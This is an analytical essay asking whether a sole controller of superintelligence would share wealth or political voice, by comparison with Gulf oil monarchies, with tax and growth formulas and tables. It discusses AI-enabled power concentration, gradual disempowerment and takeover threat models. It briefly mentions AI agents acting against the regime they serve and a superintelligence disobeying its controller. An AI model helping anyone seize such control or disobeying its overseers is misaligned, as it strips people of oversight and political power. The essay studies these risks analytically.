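The most detailed version of this prediction is *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025). They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people earn money for them and can threaten their power by voting or revolting. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most paid work better than humans, states and companies would no longer need people to earn money for them. Like oil, AGI takes a lot of capital to develop, is likely to be controlled by a few organisations, and would give them income that does not depend on the general public. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would gain no revenue by educating children or supporting the unemployed, so Drago and Laine expect it to stop. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

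Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of state revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 30 per cent in Norway, and Drago and Laine would take a shift towards figures like these as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. But Norway treats its citizens very well, so the source of a state's revenue shows how easily it could do without its citizens' money, not how it will treat them.

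Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison in *Position*, a conference paper that proposes a tax on AI use. They draw on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which argues that governments will become less responsive as AI takes over the work of the economy and the state, even if nobody sets out to seize power. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to let its citizens take part in government.

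The tax side of this argument can be put into numbers. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work:

maximum labour tax ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the limit falls as follows:

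| Workers' share of income | 60% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most the government can raise from them (share of GDP)** | 46% | 18% | 4.9% | 1.0% |

All taxes together bring in less than 5 per cent of GDP in the Gulf. If workers came to receive only 5 per cent of national income, any government would depend on their taxes about as little as Gulf monarchies depend on taxes now.

The Korea Times' *The AI curse* (2026) describes democracy as a bargain between people who need one another, which AI could weaken by making elites less reliant on labour, taxes and consent. Logos Press' *The AI Curse*, which appears to be a version of the same essay, adds that people who live on benefits might consume as much as before while their citizenship weakens. They could then be comfortable but powerless, as many Gulf nationals are, whereas *The Intelligence Curse* concentrates on whether people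 would be poor.

People who fear concentrated AI differ on the precedent and the remedy. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter in an AI newsletter, proposes making AI available to everyone. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, considers an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI destroys democratic institutions and the social fabric. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. If he is right about the precedent, generous benefits might not prevent most of the harm.

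### What changes if there is only one controller?

The idea of a sole controller comes from a different group of writers, whose view *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. In this view, whoever first builds a superintelligence uses it to speed up AI research, so their lead keeps growing. The leader then develops weapons that can cheaply disable rivals' defences, and stops rivals from building their own superintelligence. This assumes that the AI obeys its operators, which many other experts doubt. Amadori and colleagues also point out that a state could win such a race and still be unstable at home.

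*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that almost all power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. Dictators have always needed supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but AI that followed a dictator's orders could do both.

Having one controller instead of many removes one of Drago and Laine's reasons for expecting neglect. They argue that a government that taxed AI companies to give everyone a basic income might fall behind governments that spent the money on more AI. A controller without rivals could spend as much on people as they liked without that risk.

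Sole control also removes some protections. People who dislike their government can sometimes move to another country or seek its help. Other governments can also pressure a ruler or withhold recognition, which helped Kuwaitis get their assembly, but a ruler of the whole world would face no other governments. A single controller could therefore afford to be more generous than competing states and would be under less pressure to give anyone a vote.

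### Why would the controller not share power?

The argument that a sole controller would concede no voice has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers give citizens a lasting say in government only when they need something that citizens can withhold, such as taxes, labour or military service.
2. The sole controller of a superintelligence would need none of these things.
3. So the controller would not give people a lasting say in government.

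The prediction depends on the claim that rulers share power only when they need something from their people. The history of English parliaments shows that a king who needs taxes may have to share power, but not that kings never share it for other reasons. The Gulf is better evidence for the claim, though its six monarchies are hardly independent cases. Kuwait's rulers allowed an elected assembly when they needed Kuwaitis to vouch for them and closed it when they did not, and citizens gained no political say when the region introduced sales taxes.

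Oil monarchs depend on soldiers, police and officials. The premise that a controller of superintelligence would need nobody goes further, and is an assumption about the technology. The shah's commanders abandoned him, but an army of machines would do the same only if its builders had designed it to refuse some orders.

The controller would take time to reach this position. The Korea Times notes that data centres need land, water, electricity and local permission, which residents can refuse. In a March 2026 Gallup survey of Americans, 71 per cent of respondents opposed building a data centre in their area, and 48 per cent of respondents were strongly opposed. Citizens therefore have some bargaining power while AI still needs new sites. But residents can block a data centre only if officials have to listen to them. The need for local permission helps people defend political power they already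 have, but it would do little to help them gain it. In Kuwait, where the state owns nearly all the land and the emir makes the laws, the same opposition would achieve much less.

If a small group controlled the superintelligence, its members might have a say that the public did not. Suppose the AI obeyed an order only if three of five people approved it. Each of the five would need support from others in the group, which would give them something like the influence of the senior Saudi princes who removed King Saud. That influence would last only as long as no member could control the AI alone. A member who gained sole control could sideline the others even more thoroughly than the Saudi crown prince has sidelined his relatives.

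### Would the controller neglect everyone else?

A ruler who gives people no political say may still provide benefits, and on this point the predictions of the intelligence curse fit the oil states less well. Drago and Laine expect that most people would at best live on the charity of the powerful, and at worst would be unable to earn enough to survive and get no help.

Their main example of a resource-rich country that neglects its people is the Democratic Republic of Congo. It has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence of how rentier rulers behave, because minerals still in the ground bring in no rent and the country has suffered decades of war.

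*The Intelligence Curse* also quotes Eibl and Hertog, who expect oil-rich regimes to enrich a narrow elite and provide little welfare, all else being equal. But that was an assumption they could not test.

Irwin and colleagues go further, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. They give no figures, and the claim is almost certainly wrong for the two Gulf states. The Saudi government plans to spend about $18,000 per national in 2026, or $49 a day, 23 times the poverty line used for Congo. Government spending is not household income, and some Saudis are poor, but the state pays cash to low-income families. Oman could hardly have cut child deaths as far as it did if most of its families were destitute. Many foreign workers in both countries are poor, but the claim is about citizens.

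Venezuela fits the description better, since most of its people fell into poverty when the economy collapsed in the 2010s. But its government was running out of money, whereas the intelligence curse is about rulers who have plenty of money and no reason to spend it on the public.

The six Gulf monarchies have had large oil and gas revenues for decades and little economic need for their nationals' work, yet all six provide them with substantial benefits. So neglect is not the general rule among rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes. But some rulers have neglected their citizens, as in Equatorial Guinea and in Oman before 1970, and a sole controller of superintelligence could behave like either kind of ruler.

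### What would it cost to share?

The world now produces roughly $115 trillion a year. Suppose that a superintelligence raised this a hundredfold, and that the controller gave every person $50,000 a year, about what Kuwait spends per national:

- $115 trillion × 100 = $11,500 trillion
- $50,000 × 8 billion people = $400 trillion
- $400 trillion ÷ $11,500 trillion = 3.5 per cent

The share depends on how far output grows:

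| World output compared with today | Cost of $50,000 for everyone, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Same as today | 348% |
| 10 times | 35% |
| 100 times | 3.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.35% |

Spending as much on every person on Earth as Kuwait spends on each of its nationals would take more than three times what the world now produces. If the world produced a hundred times as much as it does today, the controller could do this and still keep more than 96 per cent of output.

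The controller would not have to be unusually kind, either. Giving away a constant 3.5 per cent of output would provide each person with about $500 a year now and $50,000 a year in the richer world. If controllers care about other people even slightly, most of the increase in what people receive would come from growth on this scale.

These estimates are rough. Nobody knows whether output could grow a hundredfold, and the amount of land would not grow with it. If the controller or a few others owned most of the land, rents might take up much of the $50,000.

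Some rulers have also refused to share when it would have cost them very little. Equatorial Guinea's resource rents were about $8,000 a head. If basic health care had cost $200 a head, President Obiang could have paid for it with 2.5 per cent of those rents, yet infant deaths remained very common. Low cost makes sharing likely only if the ruler wants something from it.

A controller might also have other uses for the money. Drago and Laine suggest that the powerful might want to settle Mars or spend heavily on their own security. Someone who could use any amount of resources would see $400 trillion a year as a real loss, however small a percentage it was.

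### Three reasons to share

Oil rulers seem to have shared for several reasons, each of which leads to a different prediction:

| Reason for sharing | What would happen to the benefits | Nearest case among the oil states |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolt | They would end once revolt became hopeless | Oman in the 1970s |
| Wanting people to be dependent | They would continue, for people who obeyed | Kuwait, where losing nationality means losing benefits |
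| Attachment to people, or a wish for legitimacy | They would continue because they were cheap | No clear case; perhaps Qatar in part |

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies to build welfare states, but that such threats would probably not work against a ruler with AI. A ruler who gives in to a threat gains nothing from looking after people beyond ending that threat, and can return to repression later. AI would also help the state detect nearly every threat, and autonomous drones might defeat any armed uprising. Under the bargain model, a ruler who makes revolt hopeless has no reason to pay anyone.

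Oman seems to contradict this, because its government kept expanding services long after defeating the rebels. But the sultan still ruled through soldiers and officials who could have changed sides, and cuts might have started another revolt. No oil ruler has been completely safe, so none can show how a completely safe ruler would behave. If rulers share wealth mainly out of fear, the controller would be most generous early on, while rivals and crowds could still do harm, so large payments in those years would not guarantee later ones.

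But rulers can misjudge danger. An anxious controller might keep paying people who posed no threat, much as Qatar raised pay in 2011 although it had had no uprising. The same anxiety could also lead to harsher policing, as it may have in the Emirates.

A controller who wanted people to be dependent would give them things they could not store, sell or take elsewhere, and would withdraw those things from critics. The Gulf states do this imperfectly. In 2011, for example, Bahrain had to identify protesters before it could punish them by dismissing them from their jobs. An AI that read everyone's messages could stop a person's income within minutes of a complaint and restore it just as quickly after an apology. People might then live comfortably but be afraid to complain.

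This prediction's weak point is that dependants are mainly useful to a ruler who worries about disobedience. A controller whom nobody could resist might not bother with the conditions or the payments. Conditional benefits therefore seem most likely if the controller still has something to fear or enjoys being obeyed.

Some rulers may care about their people, or want them to regard their rule as rightful. Moritz's interviews with government supporters suggest that such ties between rulers and citizens exist in the Gulf. Benefits given for these reasons could last indefinitely, because they would not depend on anyone threatening the controller and their cost would be trivial.

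Gulf rulers' attachment stops at their own nationals, however, and a controller might draw a similar line. Giving $50,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans and nobody else would cost $17 trillion, or 0.15 per cent of a hundred times today's world output. Including everyone in the world would cost about 23 times as much. Gulf nationals want to keep others out to protect their share of the rent. That motive would nearly disappear at a hundred times today's output, so whom to include would depend mostly on whom the controller cared about.

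Wanting legitimacy is a less reliable reason to share than caring about people, because a controller might get approval without sharing. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that the people who controlled AGI could manipulate populations into willingly accepting them as leaders.

Attachment also depends on the ruler. Said bin Taimur and his son ruled Oman very differently, and Omanis had no say in which of them ruled. A controller could grow bored or bitter, or leave the superintelligence to an heir who didn't care.

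A real controller would probably have several of these reasons at once. While the controller was still insecure, outsiders would have trouble telling the reasons apart, because all three would produce generous payments. The difference would become visible only when nobody could threaten the controller, and by then it would be too late to act on it.

### Why sharing would not lead to voice

None of these reasons would lead a controller to share power. A frightened ruler may concede some influence, but mostly when there isn't enough money to keep people quiet, and a controller of superintelligence would have plenty. A controller who wanted dependants would avoid giving them rights that made them less dependent. A ruler who is fond of the people can ask them what they want and still decide everything, as the richer Gulf rulers do.

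Economic growth would not make the controller more willing to share power either. At a thousand times today's output, the $50,000 payments would take a tenth of the share of output that they take at a hundred times. But a parliament that could dismiss the controller would still take away the controller's final say, and the controller would have more to lose by accepting it.

The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI. Irwin and colleagues want a percentage surcharge on each sale of AI output to final customers, and they urge governments to pass such laws before those governments lose the incentive to look after people. This could work while AI companies have to obey governments. But no government could force a sole controller to pay the tax, so the controller could treat any payment as a gift.

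A controller might still give up power out of conviction. In 2008 Bhutan held its first parliamentary elections because its kings wanted them, although many of their subjects were content with the monarchy. The state relied heavily on foreign aid and on selling hydroelectricity to India, so it too had rents. But Bhutan was a poor country with a powerful neighbour, and its king had far less to give up than a Gulf emir. No ruler with rents as large as the Gulf's seems to have made a similar concession without pressure.

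## Where does the comparison with oil states fail?

The comparison fails mainly because oil rulers depend on other people in ways that a controller of superintelligence might not. Foreigners buy their oil and protect them, and relatives, soldiers and workers keep the state running. A sole controller who didn't need such people would be even less likely than an emir to give anyone a say in government. How much wealth the controller would share is harder to predict, because they could be far richer than any emir but would have fewer reasons to share. If several parties controlled rival superintelligences, people would keep some of the protections they have now, but less money might be left for them.

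### Foreign buyers and protectors

An oil ruler gets rich by selling to foreigners and often relies on a foreign power for defence, so outsiders can put pressure on him. Britain helped remove the rulers of Abu Dhabi and Oman who would not spend their oil money, and the United States pressed the emir of Kuwait to bring back the assembly after 1991.

Outsiders have done less to help people in oil states gain a political voice than to help them gain benefits. Countries that buy the oil have done the least because they want it. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Joe Biden promised to treat the kingdom as a pariah, but as president he visited it in 2022, when oil was expensive.

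A controller of the whole world would have no foreign buyers or protectors. Its government would not be a rentier state by Beblawi's definition, because the rent would not come from abroad. But if machines did the producing, the controller would still not need a productive class at home, so the political result could be much the same.

Oil is also worth little to a ruler who can't sell it, as Qatar found in 2026 when its tankers could not get out. A controller could use what the machines made without selling any of it, so no boycott would work. Without this outside pressure, the controller would be less likely to give people benefits, but only slightly less likely to give them a political voice, since foreigners have rarely insisted on that.

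### Relatives, soldiers and foreign workers

Oil monarchies depend on people who could change sides. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways security forces restrain a government. If it harms the people its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do, as the shah's army did. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. AI forces would do neither if they worked as intended, and AI officials would not take bribes or build up power of their own.

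Honest and competent AI officials could run better clinics and schools than Kuwait's overstaffed ministries do, so each dollar spent on benefits would buy more. But a controller who did not need the loyalty of human soldiers would have less reason to look after soldiers' families. Foreign workers would lose even their wages, because a controller with robots would not need to hire them.

Machines could turn out to be less loyal than people. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Hackers can misuse their systems, AI agents can break the law or work against the regime, and machines lack the sense of honour and sacrifice that strong states rely on. Automation would also leave more citizens redundant and resentful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a cyber-attack on an automated army could give the attacker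 control of it, a risk that the rulers of oil states have not faced.

These dangers seem serious for a dictator who uses ordinary AI, but they matter less to a controller whose superintelligence is better at defence than anyone else is at attack. If the superintelligence disobeyed, there would be no controller, and the comparison with oil would no longer apply, because oil has no aims of its own. Hackers would not help the public much, because they resemble rivals within an elite more than a mass movement. A ruler would respond to them by improving security rather than public services such as clinics.

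### Would human work still matter?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models how much people's work would be worth after AGI. It separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which does not. Producing food and energy, doing science, policing and defence are probably bottlenecks, while the arts and hospitality may be accessory. In the model, as computing power grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some accessory work to people, because computing power has more valuable uses.

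People can therefore still earn money, but a wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If a machine that could do a nurse's job would earn $30,000 a year elsewhere, her wage will not rise above $30,000 however rich the economy becomes. Once AI can do all essential work, the share of national income that goes to workers is at most

people × computing power that matches one person ÷ (total computing power + people × computing power that matches one person)

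Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹. With 8 billion people, the ceiling falls as follows:

| World computing power (operations a second) | Workers' maximum share, low brain estimate | Workers' maximum share, high brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| 10²⁶ | 7% | 99% |
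| 10²⁸ | 0.08% | 44% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.0008% | 0.8% |

These are upper limits, and workers could receive much less. They also assume that a machine needs as much computing power as a brain to do the same job, and nobody knows whether that is true. Still, human work could matter for some time after AGI arrives. Even on the low estimate, computing power would have to grow 100,000-fold before the upper limit on workers' share fell below a tenth. Computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007. At that pace, 100,000-fold growth would take 45 years, though a superintelligence would presumably build computers much faster.

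In the model, total wages also end up higher than before AGI. Restrepo reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and earn there what they earn today, so a competitive economy must pay them at least as much. He notes that the argument fails if people need a scarce resource that AI also uses. It would also fail under a sole controller, who would face no competition for workers and could own the land they wanted for their zone.

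With superintelligence, workers would lose their bargaining power even if they kept their wages. Strikes by Iranian oil workers stopped nearly all the country's exports by the end of 1978 and helped to bring down the shah. Restrepo writes of an economy with AGI, "If tomorrow half the population stopped working, no one would notice."

Some workers might have a lot of power before then. If computing power is plentiful but AI learns jobs one at a time, the people who do the last essential jobs earn very high wages until AI learns theirs too. They could demand political rights for everyone, but they would have to do it quickly, and they might prefer to bargain only for themselves.

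### Would a controller gain from people's prosperity?

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. He applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler who is secure in power wants his subjects to prosper, because he can take a share of what they produce. Thompson models a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants their output. A human controller who cared nothing for people would face the same choice between taking everything now and taxing them every year. The ruler taxes if

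δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the ruler gets by taking everything, s is what the ruler gets each year afterwards, and T is the yearly tax. δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the ruler values next year's income compared with this year's. Suppose people produce 100. A ruler who takes it all (S = 100) gets only 10 a year from then on (s = 10), because people stop producing more than they need to survive. A ruler who taxes gets 40 every year (T = 40). Taxing is better if δ is above (100 − 40) ÷ (100 − 10), or about 0.67, so only a very impatient ruler would take everything.

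A ruler might even accept fixed tax rates, legal procedures or a cap on his share, so that people felt safe enough to produce more. This would give a selfish controller a reason to accept lasting limits, much as kings accepted parliaments.

But the argument depends on people producing something the ruler wants. Thompson replies that a superintelligence would have better things to do than mine zinc, so it would leave such work to people. By Restrepo's figures, however, human output would eventually be a tiny share of the total.

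People would also use land and energy that machines could use. If a town paid 40 a year in tax and machines on the same site could earn 500, the ruler would profit by moving the people out. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became unaffordable. Gulf nationals compete with the oil industry much less, mainly by burning fuel that the state could export. A controller of superintelligence would therefore be less likely than an oil state to provide benefits, because supporting people would use up resources the controller wanted.

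### Leaving the country and comparing it with others

Citizens of an oil state can move abroad or compare their own government with others. Such comparisons have helped win them benefits, as when Omani rebels resented being poorer than their neighbours. They can also encourage demands for a say in government, which is one reason Saudi Arabia and the Emirates feared a successful democracy in Egypt. A controller of the whole world would face no such comparison, and critics would have nowhere to go.

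Thompson expects that if there were several superintelligences, people would escape the greediest by moving to another's territory. The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that s is now what remains after people have left. Rulers would take less so that fewer people leave.

People can emigrate only if another state admits them, and the Gulf states admit foreigners because they want their work. If human work had little value, a rival controller would have little reason to take in refugees and might see them as a burden. Having several controllers would therefore protect people best while their work still had value.

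### Income that grows instead of running out

Oil rulers have to prepare for falling prices and empty wells. A controller's income might keep growing. In Restrepo's model, when AI also does the science,

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how much harder new discoveries become as knowledge advances. If computing power grew by 20 per cent a year and β were 2, output would grow by 30 per cent a year, or about 14-fold in ten years. Starting from a world economy a hundred times today's size, ten years of such growth would cut the cost of $50,000 a year for everyone from 3.5 per cent of output to about 0.25 per cent.

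Continued growth would make a controller of superintelligence more likely to provide benefits, since it would not have to cut them as Saudi Arabia did after 2014 and could easily afford to raise them. However, the controller would be less likely to share political power. Countries have tended to become somewhat more democratic after their oil output declined, and a controller whose income never declined would never face that pressure.

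### When the ruler dies

Replacing the ruler in 1970 greatly changed life for Omanis. The death of Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, in 1975 opened the way to elections within two years. But successions don't always help. Kuwait's emirs closed the assembly in 1976 and 2024 while the succession was unsettled, and Oman's new sultan kept absolute power when he took over in 2020.

A controller might avoid succession altogether if superintelligence could extend the controller's life or keep following the same orders after the controller's death. Thompson points out that a digital ruler has no natural lifespan, and concludes that it would be patient enough to tax people instead of robbing them. But most human rulers are patient enough too. In the example, even a man of 80, with about a 6 per cent chance of dying within the year, would prefer to tax.

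A very long reign would do little to change how generous benefits are, but it would make good or bad treatment last longer. The public would also be less likely to gain a political voice, because it would lose one of the rare moments when a new ruler needs support. Even if the controller died, an heir who inherited an obedient superintelligence would need much less support than a new king does.

### Eight billion people instead of a few million

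A Gulf ruler shares wealth with people who mostly speak his language and follow his religion, and often with families his own has known for generations. A controller of superintelligence would have all of humanity to share with. If Kuwait had divided its entire state spending in 2024/25 among everyone in the world, each person would have received about $9.

If world output grew a hundredfold, it would come to about $1.4 million a year for each person, 34 times Kuwait's oil revenue per national, so there would be enough to share with everyone. But the controller would have to care about strangers on other continents, which no oil ruler has done to anything like the same extent. Qatar's nationals are a small and familiar group, so benefits are more likely to reach all of them than to reach everyone in the world. Most of the world could be left out.

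A larger population may not help people win political influence from a controller of superintelligence. Under the authoritarian bargain model, a ruler with more people has more reason to offer them influence instead of money, but with $1.4 million a head, the controller could afford to pay everyone. The world's population would also find it harder to organise than Omanis did, and the controller could play its many nations off against one another.

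### People who already have something to lose

Gulf nationals were mostly poor and had no vote when the oil money arrived. A controller would take over a world in which billions of people can vote and expect the state to run schools and pay pensions. One reader who replied to Drago and Laine argued that not building a school is easier than closing one that people already use.

Existing public services probably make it more likely that a controller of superintelligence would provide benefits, at least at first, because ending those services would provoke people while the controller was still vulnerable. Voters, courts and parliaments could also prevent anyone from gaining sole control, which is a better chance than Gulf nationals ever had. But if someone gained it anyway, those institutions would already have failed, and a ruler can quickly close a parliament when nobody can stop him, as happened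 in Kuwait.

### Can anyone live off AI?

Another reader objected that nobody could live off AI as a sheikh lives off oil. An oil field keeps roughly the same value whatever its owner does, but an AI company would always have rivals building something better or cheaper. An owner who stopped investing would fall behind for good, so nobody would have spare income to hand out. This reader thought ordinary people would probably do even worse than under a rentier.

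The objection exaggerates how safe oil is, since its price can collapse, as it did after 2014. It is right, though, that a sheikh can spend money on hospitals without another country's oil making his own obsolete. How much sharing would harm a competitor depends on how much it gives away. Suppose two AI powers start equal, and each dollar they reinvest adds 30 cents to yearly output:

| Share of income given to people | Output after 20 years, compared with a rival that gives nothing |
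|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 3.5% | 85% |
| 10% | 63% |

Competition threatens benefits most early on, when helping people still takes a large share of output. A power that gave away a tenth of its income might lose to its rivals, but giving away 1 per cent would barely weaken it.

Drago answered a related objection, that AGI might behave like an actor with goals of its own. He said he was claiming only that the incentives were similar to those of the resource curse, not that AGI would literally behave like a resource. The same reply works against the argument from competition when the question is political voice, because a company that puts every dollar into chips needs citizens no more than a sheikh does. It is less convincing about benefits, because the Gulf monarchies share money they can spare, and a company in a race may have none.

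### One controller or several?

The race could end if one competitor's early lead in AGI becomes permanent, which RAND, an American research organisation, calls a "decisive economic advantage". Better AI brings in more money, which pays for still better AI, until rivals can no longer catch up. The winner could then live off the income from its lead, and the comparison with oil would work much better than during the race. Drago and Laine's side accepts that the incentives they describe work through competition, and that a single winner would be a different case.

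While the race continued, rivalry would leave less money to share with the public. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The model does not include welfare, but welfare would compete with speed for money just as safety does.

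War and rivalry between states used to help ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that European states became more inclusive because they needed their people's taxes and military service. They also think South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because economic growth had required educated workers. States that competed using machine soldiers and workers would not need their people in these ways.

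People's political voice would still be safer with several controllers than with one. Some controllers might be democracies whose voters kept control of the AI, as Norwegians kept control of their oil. Citizens elsewhere could see how those voters lived, and dissidents might find refuge in those democracies. It is unclear which arrangement would give people more benefits, because a sole controller could share without falling behind rivals, while competing controllers would face more pressure to share from their own people and from abroad.

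The table compares a controller with an oil monarchy. "Less likely" means less likely than in the Gulf.

| Difference from an oil state | Benefits under one controller | Voice under one controller | If several controllers compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No foreign buyers or protectors** | Less likely | Slightly less likely | Other powers can still apply pressure |
| **Machines replace soldiers, officials and foreign workers** | Less likely, though services could be better | Less likely | Much the same, but rivals may hijack the machines |
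| **Human work loses most of its value** | Less likely | Less likely | Wages hold up better, but strikes lose their force |
| **Machines want people's land and energy** | Less likely | Little effect | Possibly worse, as each power races to expand |
| **Nobody can leave or see a better government** | Less likely | Less likely | Some people can leave, if another power admits them |
| **Output grows instead of running out** | More likely | Less likely | The race uses up much of the growth |
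| **The ruler may never need a successor** | Whatever the ruler chooses lasts longer | Less likely | A rival could still remove the ruler |
| **The public is all of humanity** | Less likely to reach everyone | Less likely | Each power probably favours its own people |
| **Many people already have services and votes** | More likely at first | More likely only while control is incomplete | More likely, especially in democracies |
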